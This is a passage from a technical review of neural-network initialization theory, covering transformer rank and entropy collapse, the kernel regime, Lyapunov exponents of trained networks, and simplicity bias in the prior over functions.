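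The position of the normalization layer also matters. The original Post-Norm design normalizes after each skip connection, which resets the size of the signal. Pre-Norm normalizes only the input to each attention or fully connected block, so the signal on the skip path keeps growing. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies decoders, in which a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. For long sequences, its formula reduces to the same rule, with s = 1/9 under standard initialization. In Post-Norm, s keeps that value in every layer, so 48 layers of attention multiply r/(1 − r) by about 160. In Pre-Norm, s shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to depth. If it starts at 1/9 and falls as 1/l, the same 48 layers multiply the ratio by only about 1.6. The same effect turned exponential decay into a power law in residual networks.

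Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by subtracting the uniform average from the attention weights of untrained networks, which suppressed the growth in similarity. They also trained 48-layer Post-Norm decoders on a large collection of web text. In the runs that collapsed, the loss stayed near that of a model that ignores context and predicts each token from its frequency.

Earlier proofs of this clustering usually assumed that every layer has the same weights, which is unrealistic at initialization. *Homogenized Transformers* (Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet, 2026) finds that tokens can still cluster in attention-only networks with independent weights in every layer and head. How strongly they cluster depends on the vector dimension, the sequence length and how sharply attention discriminates between tokens.

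Large query and key weights cause a different failure, entropy collapse, in which each token attends to only a few others, determined by the random weights. Giorlandino and Goldt locate the transition using a model of disordered magnets in which each state has a random energy. For normalized, uncorrelated tokens in a very long sequence of length T, the transition occurs when the standard deviation of the attention scores reaches √(2 ln T). This is about 3.7 for 1,024 tokens, although in finite sequences the theory becomes less accurate from about half that value. Under the initialization that Wang and colleagues describe, the standard deviation is about 1/3, so rank collapse is the more relevant danger.

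The theory accurately predicted how similar tokens become in an untrained BERT model, a type of transformer in which every token attends to all the others. Giorlandino and Goldt also trained 60-layer models on a dataset of short stories, using two initializations from each of the rank-collapse, entropy-collapse and trainable regions. Only the models initialized in the trainable region learned. Six initializations are a small sample. In decoders, the theory applies only to tokens late in the sequence, because early tokens have few others to attend to.

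Koubbi and colleagues describe earlier work on an "edge of chaos" for transformers, which found separate transitions for the forward signal and the gradients and recommended initializing where the two cross. In a plain network the two transitions coincide because χ₁ governs both. Giorlandino and Goldt propose subtracting the average value vector from the output of attention, which removes the cause of rank collapse and brings the transformer closer to the plain case. The fully connected parts could then start on their own edge of chaos, and a signal could in theory pass through any number of layers.

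### Which designs still have an order–chaos line

The following table covers networks at initialization.

| Design | Boundary between order and chaos |
|---|---|
| Plain network of finite width | Present, but shifted by an amount that depends on width |
| Plain network with dropout | A gradual transition while dropout is on |
| Residual tanh or ReLU network without normalization | None |
| Plain tanh network with layer normalization | Present, but set only by σ_b²/σ_w² |
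| Plain ReLU network with layer normalization | Critical without biases, ordered with them |
| Plain network with batch normalization | None, since the variances have no effect |
| Transformer | Two kinds of collapse, with limits that depend on depth and design |

Measurements on recent language-model architectures support the last row. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the weights inside the blocks of trained language models with random ones, in 156 runs at different scales. They passed 96 long documents through each network and measured how far apart the documents were, relative to the variation among the tokens within each document. They also measured how many directions that variation covered.

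At small weight scales, most networks drifted with depth toward a region where tokens within a document barely differ. At large scales, most drifted toward noise, where tokens vary in many directions and documents are hard to tell apart. Near the transition, outcomes were mixed.

These two regimes differ from the ordered and chaotic phases. In an ordered network, different inputs become alike, whereas in the collapsed transformers the tokens within each document became alike but the documents remained distinct relative to the small variation among their tokens. A transformer can therefore lose nearly all the information about word order and content within a text and still distinguish one text from another.

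In a plain network that is much wider than it is deep, σ_w², σ_b² and the activation function determine the phase. They don't determine a phase in the original sense in a residual network or a transformer. To analyze those networks, you also need to know the depth, the strength of the skip connections and where the normalization layers are, and to specify whether the correlation is between inputs or between tokens.

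## Which assumptions fail once the weights are trained

The variance and correlation maps hold for freshly drawn random weights. Gradient descent makes the weights depend on the training data, and a single learned pattern can then change how a layer transforms its inputs while barely changing the weight variance.

### What the two maps require

The output of neuron j in the layer below is h_j = φ(z_j). Squaring the weighted sum Σ_j W_ij h_j produces N² products of the form W_ij W_ik h_j h_k. *The Mean-Field View of Deep Learning*, a review of the theory, shows that every product with j ≠ k averages to zero at initialization, because the weights have mean zero and are independent of each other and of the layer below. If that layer has 1,000 neurons, the theory drops 999,000 of the million products. Even if each of these is tiny, together they can matter if most have the same sign.

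The derivation needs weights that have mean zero and are independent of one another and of the data. It also starts from Gaussian weights, but this matters least, because wide networks with many other weight distributions have the same limit. Independence from the data matters most, and the first step of training ends it. As Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) write in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, gradient descent changes W_ij in proportion to the gradient at neuron i times h_j, the layer's jth input. For one training example, the update is a column of gradients times a row of inputs, which is a rank-one matrix that lines up with the layer's input for that example.

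### One learned direction in a random matrix

Take a layer of 1,000 neurons without biases, and let G be its random weight matrix with σ_w² = 1.5. Suppose that training adds one pattern:

W = G + θ u vᵀ,

where u and v are vectors of length 1 and θ is the strength of the pattern. The layer now measures how far its input points along v, multiplies the result by θ and adds it along u. Let u have random signs, so that the average weight stays near zero, and let θ be 2.5. This is about the largest factor by which G alone stretches any vector, which is 2σ_w, or 2.45.

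Estimating σ_w² from the new matrix as N times the mean squared weight gives 1.506 instead of 1.5, because the pattern adds only θ²/N to the estimate.

Now send two images of a 3 and one of an 8 into the layer. Suppose that every pair has a correlation of 0.5 in the outputs of the layer below, and that v separates the digits: its cosine with the activity is 0.4 for the 3s and −0.4 for the 8. With G alone, every pair would keep its correlation of 0.5. The pattern adds (2.5 × 0.4)² = 1 to the variance of each pre-activation, which rises from 1.5 to 2.5 in units of the mean squared activity below. It also adds 1 to the covariance of the two 3s and subtracts 1 from the covariance of a 3 and the 8. Both covariances were 0.75, so the new correlations are

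- two 3s: 1.75 / 2.5 = 0.70
- a 3 and the 8: −0.25 / 2.5 = −0.10.

No correlation map can describe this layer, because a correlation map gives exactly one output correlation for each input correlation. Here, an input correlation of 0.5 produces output correlations of both 0.70 and −0.10.

The slope at c = 1, χ₁, has the same problem. If two inputs to the layer differ slightly along v, the weights multiply their squared distance by 1.5 + 6.25 = 7.75. If they differ in a random direction, the factor is about 1.506. Because χ₁ averages over all directions, it hardly changes even though the layer has become far more sensitive along v, the direction that matters for the task.

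Shuffling the entries of W leaves the weight variance unchanged but removes the pattern, and every pair of images again has a correlation of about 0.5. Therefore, σ_w² computed from trained weights does not determine which phase a network is in.

A uniform shift of the weights can have a similar effect. ReLU outputs are never negative, so a small positive mean in the weights adds up across the layer. In a critical ReLU layer of 1,000 neurons, the weights have a standard deviation of about 0.045. Raising each weight by 0.0025 doubles the mean squared pre-activation and gives two unrelated inputs a correlation of 0.66 one layer later, compared with 0.32 without the shift.

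The singular values of W are more informative than its variance. Those of G fill the range from 0 to 2.45. According to random-matrix theory, the learned pattern produces a singular value at θ + σ_w²/θ, or 3.1, and an outlier this far outside the range is evidence of learning. But a pattern produces an outlier only if θ is larger than σ_w, which is 1.22 here. A pattern with θ = 1 would leave no outlier and still move the two correlations to 0.55 and 0.36, so a spectrum that looks random is not evidence that the weights are random.

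### The kernel regime

One kind of training leaves the two maps intact. A very wide network has so many weights that it can fit the data while each weight barely moves. In the usual scaling, the strength θ of what a hidden layer learns shrinks as 1/√N, so the hidden layers keep responding to inputs as they did at initialization.

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes this kind of training. If f(x) is the network's output for input x, then

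Θ(x, x′) = Σ_w (∂f(x)/∂w) (∂f(x′)/∂w),

where the sum runs over all weights and biases. Suppose that the output for x′ is too high by e. To reduce the squared error, gradient descent changes each w by −η e ∂f(x′)/∂w, and this changes the output for x by −η e Θ(x, x′). The kernel thus measures how much a correction for one input affects the output for another.

In the infinite-width limit, the neural tangent kernel Θ is the same for every random draw of the initial weights and stays constant during training, so training amounts to regression with a fixed kernel. The activation function and the initial variances determine that kernel. The initial phase therefore affects the trained network in this limit, and Xiao and colleagues derived how.

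For an input paired with itself, each layer multiplies the neural tangent kernel by χ₁ and adds q*. For two different inputs, each layer multiplies the kernel by f′(c), the slope of the correlation map, and adds their covariance.

In the ordered phase, both kernel values approach q*/(1 − χ₁), so correcting the output for one image moves the outputs for all the others by nearly the same amount. Gradient descent quickly gets the average output right but can hardly separate the images, and the number of steps it needs grows exponentially with depth, on the scale −1/ln χ₁. The tiny remaining differences between kernel values still reflect how similar the images are, so a network that fits the data can also generalize.

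In the chaotic phase, the kernel of an input with itself grows as χ₁^l, while the kernel between different inputs stays finite. At σ_w² = 2.5 and σ_b² = 0.05, the first is several hundred times the second after 50 layers. Gradient descent can correct each training image almost without disturbing the others, which makes fitting easy. But what it learns from the training images hardly affects the output for a new image either. Xiao and colleagues compare such networks to hash functions, which send similar inputs to unrelated outputs. They predict that generalization fails over a depth scale of

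ξ* = −1 / ln(f′(c*)/χ₁).

In this example ξ* is about 5 layers, whereas the 6ξ_c rule allows 72 layers for training.

On the edge of chaos, the kernel's value for an input paired with itself and its value for two different inputs both grow in proportion to depth, and the second tends to a third of the first. The ratio of the kernel's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, which governs how many steps training takes, settles near half the number of training examples at any depth. Predictions for new images shrink in inverse proportion to depth, which is slow enough for these networks to generalize with thousands of layers.

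Xiao and colleagues tested these predictions on convolutional networks of finite width, training on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at every combination of 20 weight variances and 20 depths. Deep in the chaotic phase, every network reached perfect training accuracy, but test accuracy was around 10%, which is chance. In the ordered phase, training accuracy fell with depth, but the networks generalized better. The two depth scales matched the boundaries of the regions where networks trained and generalized.

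The theory does not directly apply to networks that are too narrow, have large learning rates or use a different scaling of the parameters. *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* shows that the phase also affects whether the theory applies. The experiments used tanh and ReLU networks of width 256, trained on 128 MNIST images with a bias variance of 1. In the ordered phase, the kernel changed little during training at any depth. In the chaotic phase, it changed substantially, and the change grew with depth. Near the edge, the change was larger than in the ordered phase but still well below the kernel's original size.

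The kernel also varied between random draws, and in the chaotic phase this variation grew exponentially with the ratio of depth to width. The prediction that chaotic networks fail to generalize is therefore most reliable for networks that are much wider than they are deep. The kernel's stability in the ordered phase is less impressive given that most of the 20-layer ordered networks never reached a low training loss, since the kernel tends to change little when a network learns little.

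### Output scale, width and feature learning

In feature learning, the hidden representations change substantially during training. Whether this happens in a very wide network depends largely on the scale of its output, which the phase diagram does not include.

Suppose the output has to change by 1, and the change comes from the N neurons of the last hidden layer. If the output weights have a typical size of 1/√N, each neuron only needs to change by 1/√N in the direction that helps, because N × 1/√N × 1/√N = 1. With 10,000 neurons, each changes by 0.01, and with infinitely many, the representation doesn't change at all, which is called the kernel regime. If the output weights have a typical size of 1/N instead, each neuron has to change by about 1 whatever the width, so the network must learn features. The learning rates also have to scale with width, or the neurons would not change that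 much in a reasonable time.

Multiplying the output by a constant has a similar effect at fixed width. The larger the constant, the less the hidden layers have to change to produce the required change in the output.

None of this changes the activation function or the variances of the hidden layers, so χ₁ and the phase stay the same. A critical network can be in the kernel regime or learn features, depending on its output scale. The best-known infinite-width theory of training excludes feature learning, but in *When Bias Meets Trainability* (2026), Bassi, Baity-Jesi and colleagues credit Greg Yang and Edward Hu with showing in 2021 that infinitely wide networks can learn features outside the NTK scaling. At finite width the two axes do interact, as the kernel measurements in the chaotic phase show.

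Storm and colleagues show in a simple example what a wide network can do without feature learning. They left the weights of two hidden layers random and trained only the output weights to separate two classes of points in a plane. The error fell as the hidden layers became wider. Training all the weights lowered the error further, so the random features were useful but not as good as learned ones.

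### Lyapunov exponents after training

Since σ_w² no longer identifies a phase, researchers measure the sensitivity of trained networks directly. They usually compute the largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent,

λ = (1/L) ln s₁,

where s₁ is the largest singular value of the input-output Jacobian J at a given input. It follows the small change that the network stretches most. They call a network supercritical if λ is positive and subcritical if it is negative.

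In a very wide random network with few inputs or outputs, λ is close to half of ln χ₁, and λ = 0 marks the edge of chaos. Training breaks this connection because one learned direction can make λ positive while most small differences still shrink, as in the rank-one example. A supercritical trained network is therefore not necessarily in the chaotic phase.

The strongest evidence that training leads to criticality comes from Storm and colleagues. They trained tanh networks with 8 layers of 50 neurons on points inside and outside a circle, with initial χ₁ values of about 0.82, 1 and 1.22. In all three cases, the distribution of exponents over inputs was centred on zero after training.

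λ varied widely between inputs around that average. In narrow, deep networks, it was high along the boundary between the classes and low elsewhere. A network trained on MNIST, with 16 layers of 20 neurons and an accuracy of 98.88%, had small or negative exponents in the middle of each digit's cluster and larger ones between clusters. Test errors were more common where λ was high. When Storm and colleagues gradually altered an image of a 9 until the network classified it as a 4, λ rose near the boundary and fell again beyond it. A wide random network at the edge has nearly the same sensitivity at every input, whereas λ averaged zero in these trained networks because they contracted in some places and expanded in others.

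The singular values also separated as the networks became deeper. On the ridges, the largest levelled off, because the output only has to change by a fixed amount across the boundary, while the second largest shrank exponentially. One direction therefore dominated, as in the rank-one example, but across the whole network. The ridges faded as the width increased, which is consistent with the networks approaching the kernel regime.

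*Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) also finds ridges at the decision boundaries of neural ODEs, which replace separate layers with a continuous flow. But a good classifier doesn't need ridges. In *Dynamics to decision* (2026), Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki analyze two equally likely classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread in every direction. Let r be the signed distance from the boundary and α a constant that is larger when the classes are easier to separate. If the network minimizes squared error with targets of −1 and 1, the best output is tanh(αr/2), which is steepest at the boundary. If it minimizes cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the best score before conversion to a probability is αr, which is equally steep everywhere. The two networks classify every input the same way, but only the one trained with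 squared error has a ridge in its scores. Storm and colleagues' circle experiment used squared error.

### Does training lead to criticality?

In other feedforward networks, training moves λ away from zero. Vock and Meisel (2026), in *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, trained networks with nine hidden layers of 1,000 tanh neurons on MNIST. With ordinary SGD, λ became steadily more positive. They also tested a rule that strengthens the incoming weights of inactive neurons and weakens those of active ones. On its own, this rule brings networks to λ = 0 whether λ starts positive or negative. Combined with SGD, the rule held λ near zero if it was strong enough, but accuracy fell as its strength increased, and SGD alone was the most accurate.

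For this experiment, the paper gives an initial weight range of −0.005 to 0.005, which would make gradients almost vanish. Elsewhere it gives a range of −0.05 to 0.05, which corresponds to a χ₁ of about 1.09 for small signals, so the networks probably started near the edge of chaos.

The loss function may explain part of the disagreement with Storm and colleagues. Squared error with targets of −1 and 1 penalizes outputs that overshoot those targets. Cross-entropy keeps falling as scores grow, even after the network classifies every training image correctly, and larger scores raise λ even if the hidden layers don't change. The tasks, widths and Jacobians also differed, so this explanation needs a direct test.

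In a student project, *Edge-of-chaos scaling survives training in tanh networks*, Jayaraman (2026) reports that a small tanh network was critical at an initial σ_w of about 1.35 after training on MNIST, up from 1.128 before training. If so, training made small differences shrink faster, the opposite of what Vock and Meisel found. Both results could be right if training stretches a few directions and compresses the rest, because Jayaraman averaged over perturbations and Vock and Meisel followed the most sensitive direction. Jayaraman's result is not yet established, but it is worth following up.

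*Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (Vock and Meisel, 2025) reports the broadest measurements, covering 80 image classifiers that others had trained on ImageNet. All of them were supercritical, but λ was closer to zero in the more accurate ones. Part of this trend could come from dividing by the number of modules, but s₁ itself was also lower in the more accurate models. Measures of criticality alone explained 32–50% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 7–20% for the numbers of modules and parameters.

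This comparison covers only finished models, so it doesn't show that λ moves toward zero during training. Since no model had a negative exponent, it also can't show whether accuracy peaks at zero or would keep improving below it. An MNIST experiment in the same paper tested this. Networks trained with cross-entropy alone remained supercritical under four initialization schemes. Adding a penalty for deviations from a target exponent improved accuracy, and of the targets −0.2, 0 and 0.2, zero worked best. Too strong a penalty lowered accuracy again. The result suggests that moderate control of sensitivity helps, but ordinary training did not reach the best exponent on its own.

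An exponent near zero isn't always a good sign, either. Vock and Meisel repeatedly trained an image generator on its own output. The generator's exponents started slightly above zero, approached zero between generations 15 and 25, and then became negative. At that point the images lost their variety, and a classifier could no longer recognize the digits.

In *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains*, Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues (2026) don't generally expect trained networks to remain near criticality, because a task introduces its own scales. They report signs of criticality in ResNets, but their analysis excludes training, so those results aren't evidence about trained networks.

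At least one feature of the edge disappears early in training, though other traces of the initial weights may last longer. Bassi and colleagues prove that very wide and deep critical networks start out strongly biased toward one class. Because the correlations between inputs are close to 1, each output neuron gives nearly the same value for every image, so the network assigns almost all images to the class with the highest value. In their experiments, the networks lost this bias during the first phase of training.

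Avoiding expansion matters more in recurrent networks, because they apply the same weights many times. A growth factor of 1.1 per step compounds to 2.4 over nine layers but to 5 × 10²⁰ over 500 time steps. In *Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ren and Feng (2026) trained LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with a separate memory state, to classify 500-token film reviews as positive or negative. The networks had between 8 and 128 hidden units, with 28 random seeds for each size.

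The branching parameter is the average number of active neurons that one active neuron triggers at the next step, and a value of 1 is critical. In the smallest networks, the measured value rose toward 1 during training and reached about 0.9 near the point of lowest test loss. Larger networks had lower values and stayed subcritical. Most networks, large or small, reached a test accuracy of about 87%, so a network didn't need to be close to criticality to perform well.

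The branching parameter is also a different quantity from λ. Ren and Feng estimated it from how slowly overall activity changes. A value of 0.9 means that a fluctuation fades by a factor of e in about 9.5 steps. A network that has to accumulate evidence over a long review needs activity that changes slowly, whether or not it is near a transition to chaos.

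## Simplicity bias and the weight variance

The initial phase might affect more than a trained network's sensitivity to small changes. Mingard and colleagues argue that tanh networks that start deep in the chaotic phase also generalize worse, because their prior over functions, P(f), is less biased toward simple ones. Their evidence comes mainly from a task small enough to count every function the network could learn.

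### The prior over functions

The inputs are strings of seven bits, so there are 128 of them. For each input the network returns a single number, which counts as 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Listing the 128 results in a fixed order gives a string of zeros and ones that identifies the function f. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

As an integral over the parameters θ, the probability that a random network computes f is

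P(f) = ∫ 1[the network with parameters θ computes f] p(θ) dθ.

Here p(θ) is the density of the random draw, and the bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Many parameter settings give the same f, and P(f) measures the share of parameter space that f occupies.

If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and a hundred million draws would almost certainly give a hundred million different functions. With real networks, different draws very often give the same function. Mingard, Rees and colleagues find in their *Supplementary Information* that, for ReLU networks and for tanh networks with σ_w = 1, the r-th most probable function has a probability of about 1/(89r), a pattern called Zipf's law. The most probable function should therefore appear about once in 89 draws.

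### What counts as simple

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. No algorithm can compute this in general, so Mingard and colleagues use Lempel-Ziv complexity, a measure of compressibility. The algorithm reads through the string and counts the distinct patterns it has to store. They average the count over both reading directions and multiply it by 7, the base-2 logarithm of the string's length of 128 bits. A constant string scores 7, and the highest score they saw among random strings was 179. The measure overestimates complexity at the upper end, because a program can print any 128-bit string by including it in full, which takes only slightly more than 128 bits.

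Teney and Hartmann also use two measures for continuous inputs. The first breaks the function into waves and takes their average frequency, weighted by the strength |f̃(k)| of each wave k:

C = Σ |f̃(k)| |k| / Σ |f̃(k)|.

The second does the same with polynomials and their order. On random networks, both measures agreed closely with compressibility. But different functions can have the same average. A function with three quarters of its strength at frequency 1 and a quarter at frequency 9 scores 3, the same as a single wave of frequency 3.

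Another kind of simplicity is insensitivity, measured by how much of the input has to change before the output does. It can rank functions differently than compressibility does, as these functions of seven bits show.

| Function | Shortest description | Single-bit flips, out of 7, that change the output |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | very short | 0 |
| Copy the last bit | very short | 1 |
| Are the last two bits equal? | very short | 2 |
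| Parity: is the number of 1s odd? | short | 7 |
| A typical random function | about 128 bits | 3 or 4 |

If each bit is written as +1 or −1, each of the first four functions is a product of bits, up to a sign, and the last column also gives its polynomial order. Parity has a short description but is as sensitive as a function can be. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* implies that random networks produce parity with probability exponentially small in the number of bits.

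Functions with similar compressibility can have very different prior probabilities. For five-bit inputs, Mingard and colleagues compared the strings 0011 and 1001, each repeated eight times. The first function outputs the second-to-last input bit, and the second checks whether the last two bits are equal. The second string never appeared in 10⁸ random draws, and networks trained on half of its inputs did not generalize well. Although the prior favours simple functions as a group, it can almost exclude a particular one.

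### Why chaotic networks are sensitive

Of these measures, insensitivity has the most direct connection to the initial phase. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* works out how many bits one has to flip before a very wide random network changes its answer. The bits are +1 or −1, so flipping one of n bits lowers the correlation with the original input by 2/n. Let Q be the variance of the output, and let F′(1) be the slope, at a correlation of 1, of the map from input correlation to output correlation for the whole network. A single flip then changes the output by a random amount with variance 4QF′(1)/n. If successive changes are independent, their total variance reaches Q after about

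h ≈ n / (4F′(1))

flips. By then the output has moved by about its own typical size, which is often enough to change its sign.

For ReLU, F′(1) is at most 1, so this takes at least n/4 random flips. Simulations with two hidden layers gave about n/3. Choosing which bits to flip reduces the number to about √(n / (2πF′(1) ln n)). With 1,000 bits and F′(1) = 1, it takes about 250 random flips or 5 well-chosen ones. For a function picked uniformly from all possible functions, it takes 2 random flips or 1 chosen flip. The paper proves the formula for chosen flips and proves that the number of random flips grows in proportion to n, but the constant 1/4 comes from the heuristic argument above.

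In a tanh network that has settled at q*, F′(1) is roughly χ₁ to the power of the depth. With χ₁ = 1.13 and 20 layers, F′(1) is about 11.5, and the 250 random flips fall to 22. A chaotic network is therefore more sensitive by construction, and its sensitivity grows with depth.

The correlation map gives a similar result for the seven-bit task. Mingard and colleagues code the bits as 0 and 1, so the neighbouring inputs 1111000 and 1110000 have a correlation of 0.87. In a very wide network without biases, ten tanh layers leave the correlation at about 0.85 when σ_w = 1, but reduce it to about 0.7 when σ_w = 1.5 and to about 0.04 when σ_w = 8. Two Gaussian outputs with correlation c have different signs with probability arccos(c)/π. Flipping that bit therefore changes the answer in about 18% of random networks when σ_w = 1, 26% when σ_w = 1.5 and 49% when σ_w = 8, compared with 50% for a uniformly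 random function.

Mingard and colleagues also prove that when the width, the depth and σ_w are all infinite, the outputs for different inputs are independent, and every function has the same probability. Without biases, any σ_w above 1 would be enough at infinite depth, because c* is then 0. How quickly the simplicity bias disappears as the network approaches this limit is still an open question.

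### The experiment on seven-bit functions

To measure the bias away from these limits, Mingard and colleagues drew 10⁸ tanh networks with ten layers of 40 neurons, for values of σ_w from 1 to 8, and calculated the Lempel-Ziv complexity K of each function. Adding up P(f) over all functions with the same K gives P(K), the probability that a random network computes a function of complexity K.

At σ_w = 1, P(K) was nearly flat, so a random network was about as likely to compute a very simple function as a very complex one, even though complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. At σ_w = 8, P(K) rose steeply, and almost all the networks computed complex functions.

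They then trained networks to reproduce particular target functions, using 64 of the 128 inputs for training and the other 64 for testing. For each target they trained from 1,000 random starts, using a variant of SGD with cross-entropy loss, and stopped each run as soon as the network got all 64 training inputs right. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions agree with any such training set. An unbiased learner that picks one of them at random gets half the test inputs wrong on average.

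On simple targets, networks that started at σ_w = 1 made far fewer test errors than those that started at σ_w = 8. The difference shrank as the target became more complex, and on very complex targets both did poorly. The function that σ_w = 1 networks learned most often was typically simpler than the target, while σ_w = 8 networks typically learned functions more complex than the target. In 10,000 runs with 100 training inputs, the σ_w = 1 networks never reached a solution with a complexity above about 70, and the σ_w = 8 networks never reached one below about 70.

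### A strong bias that is still too weak

The networks with σ_w = 8 were still strongly biased toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function. Even a weak correlation between outputs can produce a factor this large. If every pair of the 128 outputs had a correlation of only 0.05, the function that always returns 0 would be more than 10²⁵ times as probable as under a uniform prior, because the effect of a small shared tendency multiplies across the outputs.

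Even so, 10²⁵ times 3 × 10⁻³⁹ is only 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, so one would not expect to see a particular one of these simplest functions even once in 10⁸ draws. The bias has to compete with the number of functions. K bits can spell out about 2^K different descriptions, so there are roughly a million functions of complexity 20 and 10³⁰ of complexity 100. If P(f) falls as 2^{−K}, the two effects cancel:

P(K) ≈ 2^K × 2^{−K} = constant.

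Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, summarizes the effect of the phase by bounding P(f) by a multiple of 2^{−aK}, with a = 1 in the ordered phase and a < 1 in the chaotic phase. If P(f) follows this bound, P(K), the total probability of all functions of complexity K, grows as 2^{(1−a)K}. On an idealized scale from 0 to 128 bits, with a at about 0.65, one of the simplest functions would be roughly 10²⁵ times as probable as one of the most complex. A particular function of complexity 20 would be 2⁵², or about 5 × 10¹⁵, times as probable as one of complexity 100. But there are so many more functions of complexity 100 that, as a group, they would be 2²⁸, or about 270 million, times as probable as those of complexity 20.

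Training data can overcome only part of this imbalance. Mingard and colleagues approximate the probability of learning a function of complexity K from m training examples as

P(K | data) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε)^m,

where ε is the error rate of the functions of complexity K that come closest to the target. They average the last factor over the best five. A function that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs fits 64 random examples with a probability of about 0.9⁶⁴, or 1 in 850. When P(K) is flat, this penalty is enough to favour functions close to the target. When P(K) rises by a factor of millions, a complex function that is often wrong can still win.

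This formula predicted the complexity of the learned functions well, even though it does not include gradient descent. The relative entropy between the predicted and measured distributions averaged about 0.27, compared with 2.26 between the distributions for σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8. These results do not establish how closely gradient descent follows the prior in general.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the journal version of the paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) keep this experiment but say that the bias exactly counteracts the growth in the number of functions, where the first version said only that it was strong enough to do so. They could not make the bias much stronger, but they expect that too strong a bias would make complex functions hard to learn.

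A weaker bias is therefore a disadvantage only if the target is simple. The σ_w = 8 prior gives more probability to complex functions, and its theoretical upper bound on the error is lower for the most complex targets. Averaged over all 2¹²⁸ possible targets, no learner does better than chance. At σ_w = 1, the network did worse than chance on five-bit parity, but it learned seven-bit parity well from 100 training inputs.

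### Where the effect begins

The main comparison is between σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8. The trained networks started without biases, so σ_w = 1 is the edge of chaos for very wide networks. At σ_w = 8, very deep in the chaotic phase, χ₁ is about 4.5, so ten layers multiply a small squared distance by about 3 million. Networks this chaotic are rare in practice, and comparing them with critical ones does not show whether crossing the edge has any effect.

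When a referee raised this point, Mingard and colleagues replied in the journal's *Peer Review File* that a sharp transition exists only at infinite depth. In a network of ten layers the change is gradual, and P(K) starts to depart noticeably from flat only around σ_w = 1.5. They expect the departure to come closer to σ_w = 1 in deeper networks. This is consistent with the correlation map, where χ₁ is about 1.14 at σ_w = 1.5, so ten layers multiply a small squared distance by only about 3.7. The total stretching over a ten-layer network's depth is therefore a better guide to its simplicity bias than the fact that it is slightly chaotic, from which one can infer almost nothing.

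At the referee's suggestion, they also tested networks with σ_w below 1. These had a slightly weaker simplicity bias than networks at σ_w = 1 and performed about as well after training. This suggests that the edge isn't a special point for simplicity, but it is a limited test of the ordered phase because the networks had no biases. Without biases, signals shrink until tanh is almost linear, and a linear network leaves correlations unchanged. The outputs therefore become tiny without becoming more alike, and the final classification doesn't depend on their size.

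Suppose biases are substantial and each of ten layers halves the gap between the two neighbouring inputs above. The theory then predicts a final correlation of about 0.9999, and only about 1 network in 200 gives the two inputs different answers, compared with 1 in 6 for linear networks without biases. A network with such biases should compute a constant function most of the time, which is a stronger simplicity bias than any that Mingard and colleagues report. They tried other bias variances and found no substantial differences, particularly after training, but they don't give the values.

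### ReLU networks as a control

In a ReLU network without biases, σ_w changes the scale of the output but not its sign, so P(f) doesn't depend on σ_w. In the experiments, the ReLU prior barely changed with σ_w and was very close to the tanh prior at σ_w = 1. The argument about chaos and simplicity therefore doesn't extend to ReLU networks.

ReLU networks do provide a useful control, however. Large initial weights could harm a tanh network for reasons unrelated to its prior, but those reasons might also apply to a ReLU network. With cross-entropy loss, ReLU networks kept generalizing well on simple targets as σ_w increased, while tanh networks got worse. This is good evidence that the prior matters.

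With squared error, however, both kinds of network generalized worse at large σ_w, even though the ReLU prior had not changed. Mingard and colleagues attribute this to the targets of −1 and 1, which give the output a definite scale, so that the size of the initial weights affects which solution training finds. The weight variance can therefore affect a trained network in ways P(f) does not capture, so a drop in accuracy at large σ_w is not by itself evidence of a weaker simplicity bias.

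### Larger tasks

Another referee objected that nobody uses a ten-layer network of width 40 on seven bits, and that the paper's title claimed far too much. Mingard and colleagues defended the task as a deliberately simplified model, like the Ising model, which leaves out most of the detail of real magnets. Their strongest argument is that the puzzle remains in this simpler setting, since the network can represent all 2¹²⁸ functions and could easily overfit.

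A further experiment used networks with 128-bit inputs and ten layers of 256 neurons, trained on between 1,024 and 16,384 examples. Networks with σ_w = 1 or 2 learned to copy the first bit of the input, and those with larger σ_w began to learn this too when given enough data. No network could learn a random function.

They also trained tanh networks of width 200 on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Test error increased with σ_w and with depth, as expected if total stretching matters. When they randomized some of the MNIST labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of small σ_w shrank, as it had on the Boolean task.

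The explanation is less well supported for images than for seven-bit inputs. The image networks are too large for the formula that combined the prior with the data, so the argument rests on the similarity of the patterns. Complexity is also measured differently, by the critical sample ratio, which is the fraction of images that have a differently classified input close by. This ratio measures sensitivity rather than compressibility, and sensitivity is what χ₁ predicts most directly, so a higher ratio in chaotic networks is expected. The kernel theory of Xiao and colleagues also predicts that deep chaotic networks generalize badly, without relying on simplicity. The two accounts are compatible, since both depend on the loss of correlation between the outputs for different inputs, but the image results can't show that simplicity is the better description.

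In both the seven-bit and the image experiments, training stopped when the network first classified every training example correctly. Practitioners often train for much longer, and these experiments do not show whether the difference between small and large σ_w would persist.

### Which components set the bias

Teney and Hartmann studied a much wider range of random networks, measuring the complexity of each network's output on a grid of points between −1 and 1. With ReLU, complexity was low at every depth and weight size they tried, and GELU and similar functions were only slightly more sensitive to these settings. With tanh, Gaussian and sine activations, complexity rose sharply with both depth and weight size. Width had no effect, as expected if averages over neurons govern the behaviour.

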